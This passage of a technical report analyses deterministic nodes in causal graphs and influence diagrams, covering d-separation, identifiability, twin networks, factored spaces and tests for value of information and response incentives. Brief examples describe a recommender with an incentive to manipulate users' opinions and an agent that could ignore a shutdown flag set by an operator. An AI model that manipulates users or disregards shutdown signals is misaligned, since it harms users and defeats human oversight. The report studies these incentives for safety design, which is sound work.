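Suppose the agent guesses by looking only at the heater. In the original graph, the fork Z ← Y → D connects the room and the guess, and ordinary d-separation treats it as open even when the switches are known. Eliminating Y leaves X as the only common cause of Z and D, so observing X blocks the path. This is correct if the heater always obeys switch 1. If the heater disobeys one time in five, its errors still affect both the guess and the room, and their covariance given the switches is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Eliminating a noisy node therefore creates a false independence. Projection, the standard way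 to drop a noisy node, avoids this error by joining Z and D with a two-headed arrow, which represents a possible hidden common cause.

### Effects that become identifiable

Chen and Darwiche developed elimination for the problem of deciding whether a causal effect is *identifiable*, meaning that the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables determine it uniquely. If two models fit the graph and imply the same distribution of those variables but give different values for the effect, collecting more data on the same variables can't show which value is correct.

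In an extended version of the heater example, the room has a window, which a tenant opens with probability 0.8 when the heater is on and 0.2 when it is off. With the window shut, the room's warmth depends on the heater as before. With the window open, the room is warm with probability 0.1 whether or not the heater is on. An auditor has a log of the switches, the window and the room, but not of the heater. She wants to know how often the room would be warm if someone kept the window shut.

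The true answer is 0.5, because the heater is on half the time and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The log shows a warm room in only 26% of the cases where the tenant left the window shut, because the heater was usually off in those cases. The heater is a hidden common cause of the window and the room. If it may be noisy, the effect is not identifiable. If the auditor knows that the switches determine it, she can eliminate it, and the common cause is then X, which she has on record. She works out the probability of a warm room separately for each switch setting x and averages the results:

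Σₓ P(x) · P(warm | x, window shut) = 0.5.

Chen and Darwiche give an example with the same kind of formula. The standard identification algorithm fails on their graph unless one adds that a hidden variable is functional. The auditor needs to know only that a function of the switches sets the heater, not which one. If that assumption is wrong and the heater departs from the function one time in five, the formula gives about 0.32, but the true answer is still 0.5.

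### Positivity

Identification algorithms usually assume *strict positivity*, which means that every combination of recorded values has some chance of occurring. A log that includes both the switches and the heater violates this assumption, because "switch 1 off, heater on" never occurs. If an analyst assumes strict positivity anyway, no model satisfies all her assumptions. Every effect then counts as identifiable, but only because there are no models that could give different values for it.

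Chen and Darwiche show that some positivity is unavoidable. If a cause lies upstream of the outcome, its effect is identifiable only if every value of the cause has a positive probability. This condition may not be enough. Suppose switch 1 also powers an unrecorded lamp that warms the room slightly. To measure the heater's effect, the analyst would have to compare rooms with the heater on and off while switch 1 stays the same, and her log contains no such pairs.

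Their conditions for elimination depend on what the analyst has recorded:

- She can always eliminate an unrecorded functional node without changing which effects are identifiable.
- She can eliminate a recorded one if it is neither the cause nor the outcome under study, all its parents are on record, and no positivity assumption mentions it. In that case she never needed to record it, which helps when a variable is private or expensive to measure.
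- If every functional node has at least one unrecorded parent, knowing that the nodes are functional makes no further effects identifiable.

Determinism can also make an effect unidentifiable. In one of Chen and Darwiche's graphs, an effect becomes identifiable when two hidden variables are functional, but is no longer identifiable if a recorded variable F is functional too. The formula that identified the effect needs combinations of F with other recorded values, and some of these cannot occur when F is functional.

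Chen and Darwiche (2024) generalise the idea in *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* by treating functional dependencies as one of several kinds of constraint on the possible models. They compile the effect into an arithmetic circuit, a network of sums and products, and test whether its output depends only on the recorded distribution. They also show that an effect that is not identifiable in general can be identifiable for the particular distribution the analyst has observed.

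### What elimination does to an agent's diagram

All these results are about fixed distributions. In an influence diagram, the agent chooses how its decision depends on its observations, so elimination is riskier.

After we remove a node, we can no longer use the diagram to answer questions about it. Without Y, the diagram cannot show whether the agent would respond to someone jamming the heater, or whether hiding the heater would hurt the agent. This loss is more serious if the agent might want to control the missing node. Suppose a recommender system shifts users' opinions to earn clicks, and its posts determine those opinions exactly. Eliminating the opinions turns posts → opinions → clicks into posts → clicks. The new diagram still predicts clicks correctly, but it no longer shows the incentive to manipulate opinions.

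Elimination can also give the agent information it lacks in the original diagram. Suppose an agent sees only the heater and earns one unit for correctly guessing the position of switch 2. The agent can learn nothing about switch 2 from the heater, so its best average score is 0.5. Eliminating the heater adds an arrow from each switch to the guess, so the best policy in the new diagram scores 1. The same happens whenever an agent sees a summary, such as an average, and the analyst replaces it with the values used to compute it.

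Neither problem arises if the analyst has no question about the node itself and the agent either does not observe the node or also observes all its parents. In the original heater example, the agent also sees the switches, so its best score is 0.9 both before and after elimination.

### Twin networks

Some deterministic relations come from the analysis rather than the system. Suppose that yesterday the heater was on, the tenant opened the window and the room was cold. Would the room have been warm if the window had been shut? This question is *counterfactual* because it combines facts about what happened with a supposition that contradicts one of them.

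Balke and Pearl introduced the twin network for such questions in 1994. It draws the actual and the hypothetical world side by side:

1. Copy every variable in the diagram, and let each original and its copy share the same noise.
2. In the hypothetical world, delete the arrows into the window and set it to "shut".
3. Condition on what happened in the actual world and calculate the room's state in the hypothetical one.

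*Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) describes the actual and counterfactual worlds as "stitched together" through their shared noise, so evidence about the noise in one applies to the other. Suppose the earlier equation for the room also includes noise N. The room is warm if the heater is on and the window is shut, and cold otherwise, except that N = 1 reverses the result. Yesterday the heater was on, the window was open and the room was cold, so N was 0. Had the window been shut, the room would certainly have been warm. If one knew only that the heater was on, the probability of a warm room with the window shut would be 0.9.

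Now suppose the analyst knows that the heater was on and wonders whether the switches would tell her anything more about the hypothetical room. They would not, because the room depends on them only through the heater. But the twin network contains two heaters, Y in the actual world and Y* in the hypothetical one. The coin tosses that set the switches are noise, so they feed both worlds, and there is a path

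X ← coin tosses → X* → Y* → Z*.

The observed heater Y is not on this path, so ordinary d-separation leaves the path open, which suggests that the switches matter. But shutting a window has no effect on the heater, so Y* always equals Y, and the test does not take this into account. Using D-separation instead does not help, because the marks do not show that the same function sets both heaters, as with two runs of one program. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) makes the general point that d-separation is not complete in a twin network, because the copies are related deterministically.

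### Merging the copies

The remedy is to draw one node wherever two copies must be equal. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives an algorithm that does this, producing a *counterfactual graph*. The algorithm starts from a *parallel worlds graph*, which extends the twin network to any number of worlds, and compares copies in order from the roots downwards. It merges two copies if they have the same function and noise and if each pair of corresponding parents is already a single node or has the same value, whether set or observed. The merged node keeps the children of both copies and one parent from each pair. Finally, the algorithm removes everything except the variables in the question and their ancestors.

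In the window example, the two copies of the switches merge, and then the two copies of the heater merge. The two copies of the room stay separate because the window is open in one world and shut in the other. The merged heater now blocks every path from the switches to the hypothetical room, so d-separation gives the right answer.

If the tenant had in fact left the window shut, the actual and hypothetical rooms would merge too. Merging can also expose a contradiction. "The heater was on, but would have been off with the window shut" assigns two values to one node, so the statement has probability zero.

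A simpler rule handles most cases. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) merges the copies of every variable that is not downstream of the intervention. This misses only copies that are equal because their parents happen to take the same values. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) uses a similar rule to shrink the networks it builds for diagnosis.

This rule is useful for instrumental control incentives, whose definition involves more than one world. The quantity U(Z(d)) is the score the agent would get if the room were as it would have been under another guess d, with everything else unchanged. Only the score is downstream of the guess, so the copies of the switches, the heater and the room all merge. Z(d) is therefore the same node as Z, and U(Z(d)) equals U. This confirms that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the room, whatever the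 probabilities are. In the recommender example, opinions are downstream of the posts, so their copies remain separate and the rule doesn't settle whether the agent has an instrumental control incentive on them. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) studies how the amount of computation grows with the number of worlds and notes that merging and pruning reduce it.

A copy of the agent's decision can merge with the original only if the agent follows the same policy in both worlds. If we suppose the agent was trained in a different environment, different functions determine the two decisions, even when their observations are identical.

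### Why probabilities are not enough

Merging shows which variables are irrelevant, but calculating a counterfactual requires more than the probabilities in a Bayesian network. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) explains that different sets of functions can produce the same conditional probabilities but give different counterfactual answers.

In the cold room example, N could instead be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With the heater on and the window shut, the room is warm if N is below 0.9. In every other case, it is warm if N is below 0.1. All the conditional probabilities stay the same. But the fact that the room was cold yesterday now implies only that N was at least 0.1. Had the window been shut, the room would have been warm if N was also below 0.9. The probability of that is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, compared with 1 in the earlier model.

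These two answers are also the lowest and highest consistent with the probabilities. With the heater on, 90 of every 100 rooms are cold when the window is open, and 10 of every 100 when it is shut. So if the window had been shut, at most 10 of the 90 cold rooms would have stayed cold, and at least 80 would have become warm. *Counterfactual Probabilities* gives a general procedure for finding such bounds.

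Shpitser and Pearl point out that no experiment can show how the same person fares both with and without a treatment. An analyst can sometimes make this kind of comparison for a program by rerunning it with the same random seeds and one changed input. This works only for noise she can replay, which in a recommender system includes the randomness generated from its seeds but not changes in its users' moods.

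### Single-world and multi-world graphs

Richardson and Robins's *single-world intervention graph* avoids duplicates by drawing only one world. It splits the intervened variable into two halves. The value the variable would have taken by itself keeps the incoming arrows, and the imposed value keeps the outgoing ones. Downstream variables then take the values they would have in the hypothetical world. Because the imposed half is a constant, it blocks every path through it.

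For the window, the graph has a node for what the tenant would have done, a fixed node "shut", and a node Z(shut) for the room with the window shut. Only one heater node appears, with arrows to the tenant's choice and to Z(shut). Given the heater, the switches and the tenant's choice are each independent of Z(shut). The second independence allows someone with a record of the heater to calculate the window's effect by adjusting for the heater.

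This graph omits the actual room, so it cannot represent the evidence that the room was cold. It also cannot represent U(X(d)) for the recommender, where clicks depend directly on the actual posts and, through opinions, on the alternative posts. A single-world graph is therefore adequate for an ordinary intervention but not for the definition of an instrumental control incentive.

*Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2025) provides a more general construction, the Ancestral Multi-world Network. The paper proves that d-separation in this network is sound and complete for the counterfactual independences that follow from a causal diagram. It also gives three rules for transforming counterfactual expressions. These generalise Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for transforming expressions that involve interventions.

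Completeness here is relative to the diagram. In many models that fit the heater diagram, the heater is noisy and remains informative about the room even when the switches are known, so no sound method can show from the diagram alone that the heater is irrelevant. The analyst therefore still needs marks or elimination for a heater that has no noise within each world, because merging handles only equalities between worlds.

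More expressive graphs also rest on assumptions that are harder to check. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) orders several kinds of graph by the constraints they encode and finds a trade-off between how much a graph can express and how far data could refute it. An auditor who can answer her question with interventions alone therefore has good reason to avoid the stronger assumptions of a more expressive graph.

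### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues propose starting from independent sources of randomness instead of a graph. They build on the original version of this theory in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021).

A *factored space* is a finite set of outcomes formed by combining every value of one factor with every value of the others. The heater example, without the window, has three factors: switch 1, switch 2 and the noise N. Each has two values, so there are eight outcomes. A probability distribution fits the space if the factors are independent. Every variable is a function of the outcome:

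- X = (switch 1, switch 2)
- Y = switch 1
- Z = switch 1, reversed if N = 1

The variables X, Y and Z all have the same status. There are no arrows between them and no marks, because the functions already show that X determines Y.

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that one needs to know in order to work it out. The history of Y is switch 1, and that of Z is switch 1 and the noise. When some event C has been observed, a set of factors J must meet two conditions to qualify:

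1. Among the outcomes in C, the factors in J determine the variable.
2. J *disintegrates* C, meaning that any values of J that occur in C can be combined with any values of the remaining factors that occur in C, and the result is still in C.

The history given C is the smallest set that meets both conditions. The second condition accounts for dependence that observing C creates. Suppose C is the event that the room is warm. Then the heater was either on with N = 0 or off with N = 1. Switch 1 alone determines the heater, but it does not disintegrate C, because "switch 1 on" and "N = 1" each occur in C but never together. The history of Y given a warm room is therefore switch 1 *and* the noise. Conditioning on a collider in a causal graph creates the same kind of dependence.

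Two variables are *structurally independent* given a third if, for every value of the third, their histories have no factor in common.

| Known | History of the first variable | History of the room Z | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | X: switch 1 and switch 2 | Switch 1 and noise | Switch 1 |
| The switches X | Y: empty | Noise | None |
| The heater Y | X: switch 2 | Noise | None |

Once the switches are known, the heater is constant, so its history is empty. Once the heater is known, switch 1 is also known, and only switch 2 remains uncertain in X. The three rows of the table match the three facts that no single graph could represent with d-separation.

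Garrabrant and colleagues prove a soundness and completeness theorem: two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are independent given it in every distribution that fits the factored space. The theorem covers every variable one can define on the space, including sums, averages and comparisons that are not drawn as nodes.

They also prove the stronger result that an independence is structural if it holds throughout any region of the possible distributions, however small. Their proof expresses the independence as a polynomial equal to zero, as the measure-zero defence of faithfulness does, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. That defence failed in the causal graph because of the heater's wiring. It works in the factored space because the wiring is part of the functions there, and the parameters describe only the factors.

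### Independences that D-separation misses

Histories also reveal three independences from the previous section that D-separation misses:

- **Working backwards.** The guess and the score together determine the room's state. Given both, the history of Z is empty, so Z is independent of the heater.
- **Part of an input.** A lamp usually follows switch 1, with a noise factor of its own. Given the heater, the history of X is switch 2 and that of the lamp is its noise, so they are independent.
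- **Two runs of one program.** Both guesses are the same function of the same factors. Given one guess, the history of the other is empty.

The framework works here because a variable's history depends on which function sets the variable, while a mark shows only that some function sets it. An auditor who cannot read the agent's code therefore cannot work out the history of the agent's output.

The prize for two matching coins is statistically independent of each coin only because the coins are fair, so it still depends structurally on each one, as Garrabrant and colleagues intend.

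The same convention limits what a positive verdict means for an agent. As with d-separation, a shared source of randomness shows only that an observation *might* be informative. For example, if someone encrypts a message by combining it with random bits, the encrypted text has the message in its history, but an agent that sees the text and not the random bits learns nothing about the message.

Any causal graph over finite variables can be turned into a factored space. The standard construction makes one factor for each node and each combination of its parents' values, and that factor gives the value the node would take in that case. For the switches, heater and room, this gives seven factors and 256 outcomes. Structural independence among the nodes then agrees exactly with d-separation. It also misses the same independences, because the construction includes outcomes in which the heater doesn't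 behave as it is wired to. The factored space improves on d-separation only when the analyst puts in the functions she knows, which here reduces the space to eight outcomes.

### Time order from two variables

Garrabrant uses histories to define an order in time. One variable is *before* another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, so it depends on fewer sources of randomness. With this definition, one can sometimes infer a direction from only two binary variables, even though a dependence between two variables ordinarily doesn't show which influences the other or whether a third influences both.

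Change the heater example so that switch 1 is on 30% of the time, and suppose an analyst has records of only the heater Y and the room Z. She defines a third variable M, which records whether they match. The heater and M are independent, because the room matches the heater 90% of the time whether it is on or off. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Anyone who knows Z and M can work out Y, so every factor in the history of Y is in the history of Z or of M.
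2. Y and M are independent, so their histories share no factor. The whole history of Y is therefore in that of Z.
3. By the same reasoning with Y and M exchanged, the whole history of M is in that of Z.
4. M varies, so its history is not empty. The history of Z therefore contains something that the history of Y does not, and Y is before Z.

The inference assumes that Y and M are independent because of the system's structure, not by coincidence. Suppose instead that the room's temperature was settled first and was warm 34% of the time, and someone then turned the heater on 79.4% of the time when the room was warm and 4.5% of the time when it was cold. The records would look the same up to rounding, but a small change in either heater percentage would make Y and M dependent. Whether such tuning is implausible depends on how the system came about, as with faithfulness.

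The method can break down in the original heater example. If switch 1 is a fair coin, M is independent of both the heater and the room, since 90% of warm rooms and 90% of cold rooms match. By the same argument, the heater and the room would each come before the other, so no factored space can make both independences structural. Garrabrant describes the same problem with four equally likely outcomes and calls it a major obstacle to inferring causal relations among logical statements, one use he has in mind.

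"Before" also does not mean "causes". In the eight-outcome model, the history of the heater is switch 1 and the history of X is both switches. The heater is therefore before the switches that control it, but only because X contains an additional switch. Switch 1 and the heater have identical histories, so neither is before the other, and the model does not determine whether moving the switch changes the heater or changing the heater moves the switch.

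### Interventions, decisions and infinite spaces

The missing direction matters for interventions. Jamming the heater on while switch 1 is off was easy to describe in the causal graph, but none of the eight outcomes corresponds to it. Garrabrant describes a form of counterfactual surgery that replaces the values of some factors and leaves the rest unchanged. This surgery can turn the heater on only by also turning switch 1 on. The analyst can represent the jam by adding a factor for the tenant's interference, but then the switches no longer determine the heater.

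Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value fixes all the factors in its history, so that there is only one way to change it. The heater meets this condition but the room does not, because the room can be warm with the heater on and N = 0 or with the heater off and N = 1. He also defines a weaker version, in which a variable is counterfactable relative to a quantity of interest if, once the variable is known, the factors behind it make no difference to that quantity. For a thermometer that responds only to the room's state, it does not matter how the room became warm, so the supposition "had the room been warm" is clear enough.

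The theorems hold only for finite spaces, so an analyst has to sort temperatures, for example, into a finite number of bands. Garrabrant conjectures that his version of the theorem extends to a finite number of factors with infinitely many values, but he does not expect it to hold for infinitely many factors. In an endless series of independent coins, possibly biased, "all heads" and "all tails" depend on the same coins. Yet at least one of them always has probability zero, so they are independent in every distribution.

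Inferring the model from data is also hard. Garrabrant counts 1,681 ways to split a set of eight outcomes into factors, and more than 13 million for a set of twelve. The true model may also contain distinctions that the data do not show, so a search limited to the observed outcomes could miss it. He leaves open whether any algorithm can always decide if a given time order follows from a given list of independences.

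Garrabrant's definition of observing is the closest the theory comes to an account of decisions. In the heater example, suppose the agent's policy consists of two further factors: what to guess if the heater is on and what to guess if it is off. The agent *observes* the heater if (1) its policy and the heater are structurally independent, and (2) the policy splits into one part for each heater state, such that each part makes no difference to what the agent cares about when the heater is in the other state. Both conditions hold here. When the heater is off, for example, the score depends on the noise and the "off" part of the policy, but not on the "on" part.

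This definition replaces the information link in an influence diagram, but neither paper defines an optimal policy, a material observation, a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive. Garrabrant and colleagues mention understanding agents through their goals only as a possible use of the theory. An analyst can use a factored space model to find independences that her diagram misses, but for now she needs the diagram and its interventions to work out what the agent has reason to observe or control.

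## Deciding which observations matter to the agent

Once an analyst has marked the deterministic nodes and can read independences from the graph, she can ask which observations the agent needs and which variables an optimal agent must respond to. For a diagram with one decision, Everitt and colleagues give a procedure that uses ordinary d-separation:

1. Take each observation in turn and check whether the decision and the *other* observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. If they do, the observation is nonrequisite.
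2. Delete the links from all the nonrequisite observations to the decision. The result is the *minimal reduction* of the diagram.
3. Look for directed paths into the decision in the minimal reduction.

Two theorems connect this procedure to incentives. The graph admits value of information for a variable exactly when the variable is requisite after adding a link from it to the decision. The graph admits a response incentive on a variable exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to the decision.

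### The procedure on the heater example

Step 1 classifies the switches X as nonrequisite and the heater Y as requisite, because only the heater's path to the score, Y → Z → U, stays open. Step 2 therefore deletes X → D and keeps Y → D. In step 3, the paths Y → D and X → Y → D remain, so the graph admits a response incentive on the heater and on the switches. It admits none on the room's state, which has no directed path to the guess.

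The agent can score 0.9 with either observation alone, so deleting the link from the switches is safe. But the verdict wrongly counts the heater, Y, as material, since hiding it does not lower the agent's score while the agent can see the switches.

There is no response incentive on the heater either, which counting policies shows (the count is derived here). A policy without randomness assigns a guess to each of the eight combinations of switch settings and heater state. Four of these combinations occur, and in those an optimal policy must guess "warm" when switch 1 is on and "cold" when it is off. The other four never occur because the heater would contradict its switch. The guesses assigned to them therefore do not affect the expected score, so 2⁴ = 16 policies without randomness are optimal. One of these follows switch 1 in all eight cases and ignores the heater. A response incentive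 requires *every* optimal policy to respond to the heater, so this policy rules it out.

The other fifteen policies would change their guess in at least one switch setting if someone jammed the heater into the wrong state. So even without a response incentive, a trained agent may respond to the heater, depending on which of the sixteen policies training produces.

The verdict on the switches is correct because all sixteen policies follow switch 1 in the cases that occur, and moving that switch also moves the heater. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the switches, even though they are not material.

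### The model behind a positive verdict

Everitt and colleagues prove that a requisite observation can matter by constructing a model in which it does. They pick a directed path from the decision to a utility node and an open path from the observation to the same node. In the simplest case, the observation is −1 or 1 at random, the nodes between it and the utility node copy that value, and the utility is the copied value times the decision. An agent that sees the observation can match it and score 1, while an agent that doesn't see it scores 0 on average, whatever it does.

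If the open path runs through colliders, the construction works like a code. A message and a key are each −1 or 1 at random, and the coded text is their product. An agent that sees both the key and the coded text can multiply them to recover the message, but it can learn nothing about the message from either one alone. The proof uses a chain of such products, so the agent needs the observation under test to work out the value it must match.

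For the heater, the open path is Y → Z → U. The construction sets the heater by an independent coin toss, makes the room copy the heater, and holds the switches constant. This model fits the arrows because a function may ignore its inputs. But marking Y as a function of X excludes this model, because a heater determined by the switches cannot vary if they never do.

No other model can replace it. This report's own argument is that an agent that sees the switches can compute the heater's state, whatever function sets the heater, so hiding the heater never lowers the agent's best score. The graph with the mark therefore no longer admits value of information for Y. If the switches were hidden from the agent, we could move the coin toss in the proof up to X and let the heater copy it, so the mark would not rule out value of information.

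Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. He suggests adapting the measure-theoretic arguments which show that d-connected variables are almost always dependent. Neither such a result nor the measure-zero defence of faithfulness would cover the heater, because the electrician did not choose the wiring at random.

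### A gap in the proof that deletion is safe

Deleting nonrequisite links is safe in deterministic models too, but the published proof does not quite establish this. It starts from any optimal policy and replaces the values of the nonrequisite observations with fixed ones. For example, suppose the optimal policy follows switch 1 in all eight cases, and the fixed value is "both switches off". Under the new policy, the agent guesses "cold" whatever the heater does, and scores 0.5.

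The proof assumes that the original policy also chooses well when the fixed value is combined with any value of the requisite observations. The combination "both switches off, heater on" never occurs, so an optimal policy can still choose badly in that case.

A repair derived here builds the new policy from scratch. For each value of the requisite observations, the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility given that value. In every case that can occur, d-separation guarantees that the nonrequisite observations would not change those expected utilities, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring them. In the heater example, this policy follows the heater and scores 0.9. Both theorems therefore remain correct as stated.

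### What goes wrong with D-separation

An analyst might use D-separation in step 1 to avoid the over-report. The switches are still nonrequisite, and now the heater is too, because the switches determine it and a determined end node blocks its path to the score. Each result is correct on its own, since the agent can do without either observation if it has the other. But step 2 deletes both links, which lowers the agent's best score from 0.9 to 0.5.

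With ordinary d-separation, all nonrequisite links can safely be deleted at once because d-separation has the intersection property, which Everitt and colleagues prove as a lemma. They use it to show that if each nonrequisite observation is useless given all the other observations, then the nonrequisite observations are jointly useless given the requisite ones. This inference can fail for D-separation (with a capital D), the variant that accounts for deterministic relations, because it lacks the intersection property.

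Shachter's version of Bayes-Ball for decisions avoids this mistake. It treats the decision and everything the agent sees as observed, ignores the information links, and starts the ball at the utility nodes downstream of the decision. An observation is requisite if the ball reaches it. In the heater example, the ball moves from U to D and Z, then from Z to Y, where it stops without reaching the switches. The mark on Y makes no difference because Y is observed, so the algorithm keeps the heater and drops the switches, as d-separation does. The heater is enough for the agent to score 0.9, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent needs it.

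### Delete one link, then test again

A safe way to use the marks, derived here, is to delete one link at a time. The analyst tests the observations with D-separation, removes one that is nonrequisite, and retests the rest without it. Each deletion, and therefore the whole series, leaves the best expected utility unchanged, because D-separation guarantees that the deleted observation adds nothing to those that remain.

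If the analyst deletes the switches first, she must then test the heater given only the guess. The agent's remaining observations don't determine the heater, so the path Y → Z → U is open and the heater stays. If she deletes the heater first, the path X → Y → Z → U is open and the switches stay. The agent keeps one observation and scores 0.9 either way, but which observation it keeps depends on the order of deletion, so the diagram has two minimal reductions instead of one.

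This complicates step 3, because a response incentive on a variable is impossible if *any* order of deletion leaves no directed path from that variable to the decision. Testing observations as a group avoids having to try every order. Carey defines materiality for sets of observations as well as single ones, and this report extends the D-separation test to sets in the same way. The test for a response incentive on a variable V groups every observation that is V or is downstream of V. If the decision and the remaining observations D-separate this group from utility, then some optimal policy uses only the remaining observations. An intervention on V cannot affect those observations, so that policy does not respond to V.

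For the heater, the group contains only Y. The switches and the guess D-separate Y from the score, which rules out a response incentive on the heater. For the switches, the group contains both X and Y. Removing both leaves the agent with no information on which to base its guess, so a response incentive on the switches remains possible.

| What the analyst wants to know | Test with marks | Answer for the heater | Answer for the switches |
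|---|---|---|---|
| Would hiding this observation alone lower the best score? | Test it given the decision and all other observations | No | No |
| Must every optimal policy respond to this variable? | Test it together with all observations downstream of it | No | Possibly (in fact yes) |
| Would this observation be enough by itself? | Delete one link, test again, and see what is left | Yes | Yes |

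If a mark is slightly wrong, the agent loses far more from one kind of mistake than from the other. For example, when the heater fails to follow its switch once in a thousand times, the agent loses 0.0008 if only the link from Y is deleted, but still loses 0.4 if both links are deleted.

### The two-coin contest

Shachter describes a contest with the opposite difficulty, in which two fair coins win a prize if they match. Either coin alone reveals nothing about the prize, but both together settle it. Suppose an agent guesses whether the coins have won and scores 1 for a right guess. Its best expected scores, calculated here, compare with the heater example as follows:

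| The agent sees | Switches and heater | Two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The switches and the heater are *substitutes*, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable. The coins are *complements*, since each is valuable only with the other. Testing observations one at a time is misleading in both cases, but in opposite ways.

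An auditor could start with an agent that sees nothing and work out what each observation would add. The switches and the heater would each add 0.4, but together they add only 0.4, not 0.8. Each coin would add nothing alone, but the two together add 0.5. The auditor could instead start with an agent that sees everything and remove one observation at a time. The heater example then looks harmless, because removing either observation alone makes no difference. Each coin appears to be worth 0.5, but removing both subtracts only 0.5 in total.

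The graphical tests give correct results for the coins. When the agent sees both, each coin is requisite given the other, even if the analyst marks the prize as deterministic, because one coin alone does not determine the prize. The graph also admits value of information for a single coin when the agent sees neither, although that value is zero here only because the coins are fair. If the second coin landed heads 60% of the time, an agent that saw just the first could score 0.6.

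If a graph shows that two variables are each irrelevant given some third set, then the pair is also irrelevant given that set. Shachter uses the contest to warn that a particular distribution can break this rule, as the fair coins do. The heater example does not break it, because the switches are tested given the heater and the heater given the switches, so the two tests condition on different sets.

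### Hidden inputs and shutdown flags

Everitt and colleagues call a decision counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would change the decision. They prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. For the program that predicts university grades, they propose removing this incentive by hiding the applicant's high school from the program. This can fail if the program observes a substitute for the high school.

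Suppose the program also sees each applicant's postcode. Race influences the postcode, and the postcode determines the school through catchment rules. The standard test classifies the postcode as nonrequisite because the school makes it redundant. If the designers hide only the school, the program can infer it from the postcode and remain as accurate and unfair as before. The designers need to rerun the test after each change to what the program sees, or test the school and postcode together.

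Designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example on a shutdown button. Suppose software copies the button's state to a flag, and the agent sees both. The graph admits a response incentive on the flag, as it does on the heater, but an optimal policy could read only the button and keep working when an operator sets the flag directly. This over-report could lead the designers to rely on a safeguard that the agent has no reason to obey, whereas over-reporting an unwanted incentive leads at worst to needless caution.

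### Several decisions

When an agent makes more than one decision, deleting one link can make another nonrequisite. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) therefore uses a procedure from Nilsson and Lauritzen that deletes nonrequisite links one at a time until none are left. With ordinary d-separation, every order of deletion gives the same final diagram.

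The theorem covers *soluble* diagrams, in which one can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the agent followed for earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition. In a soluble diagram, a chance node that the agent sees can have value for a decision if and only if its link to that decision remains after the deletions.

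The proof has to deal with later decisions that make earlier observations redundant. Suppose two decisions both see a random bit, and the agent scores a point if the second decision matches it. The first decision has no need to see the bit, because the second can simply copy it. To make the first decision's observation matter, the proof adds a second task:

1. The first decision sees the random bit, 0 or 1, and picks one of two hidden bits, at position 0 or position 1.
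2. The second decision sees the random bit, which position the first one picked, and the hidden bit there.
3. The second decision names a position and a value. The agent scores one point if the value is correct for that position, and another if the position matches the random bit.

The agent can score 2 if its first decision is to pick the position that matches the random bit. If it can't observe that bit at the first decision, it picks the wrong position half the time. Its best second decision is then to name the matching position and guess its value, which scores 1.5 on average. The best average score without observing the bit is therefore 1.75 (derived here), so observing it at the first decision raises the average by 0.25.

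Only one direction of the theorem carries over to diagrams with marks. A link that the d-separation procedure deletes has no value in any model that fits the graph, including deterministic ones. The proof of the converse, that any remaining link has value in some model, requires a free choice of functions and random bits, which a mark can rule out. The heater diagram is a counterexample to the converse. It has one decision, so it is soluble, and the link Y → D survives the deletions, but Y has no value in any model that respects the mark.

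Deleting links one at a time with D-separation is still safe when there are several decisions, provided that the analyst leaves the decisions themselves unmarked. The argument, derived here, is that fixing all decisions except the one being tested at their optimal rules leaves a single-decision problem, in which the agent can ignore the nonrequisite observation without doing worse. As in the heater example, the final diagram may depend on the order in which the links are deleted. None of these papers proves that the remaining links can all have value in some model that respects the marks.

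### Decisions that are themselves deterministic

van Merwijk and colleagues exclude the value of remembering a past *decision* from their theorem, because determinism gets in the way. Suppose the agent scores 1 if two decisions match and neither has any other information. The second decision appears to need to see the first, but the agent can plan to choose 1 both times.

Lee and Bareinboim handle such cases with a recursion much like the one that defines F_K in D-separation. It adds a decision to the known set once everything that decision observes is in the set. This is valid because there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. The recursion applies only to decisions, so it ignores other deterministic relations, such as a heater that follows its switch.

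Remembering a past decision can be valuable when that decision carries information. In an example from *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024), an agent observes a coin toss before making its first decision, then must guess the result in its second decision, when it can observe only the first decision. The agent can score 1 by using the first decision to signal the result, compared with 0.5 if it cannot observe that decision when guessing. The example's causal diagram is not soluble, because the right response to the signal depends on whether the first decision copied the coin or reversed it.

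The strongest known test for diagrams that are not soluble is Lee and Bareinboim's, which classifies an observation as useless if it meets several conditions. Carey and colleagues prove that one of those conditions is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. If no observation meets it, and every observation and decision passes the basic tests for relevance, then each observation is material in some model. They leave open whether the other conditions are necessary. Their proof also constructs models freely, so marks can exclude those models as well.

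Carey's thesis extends the single-decision test for response incentives to graphs with several decisions. The method replaces every decision except the one under study with a chance node, then applies the test. If the test rules out a response incentive, there is none, whatever policies the other decisions follow. The other decisions should again not be marked as deterministic, because that would limit the conclusion to policies without randomness.

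Substitutes and complements often occur together in problems with several stages, because deterministic equations link each stage to the next. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) gives the example of a consumer who lives for two periods. Her savings in the first period are her initial balance plus her income minus her spending. These savings, plus interest at a known rate, become her balance in the second period, when she does best to spend that balance and her new income.

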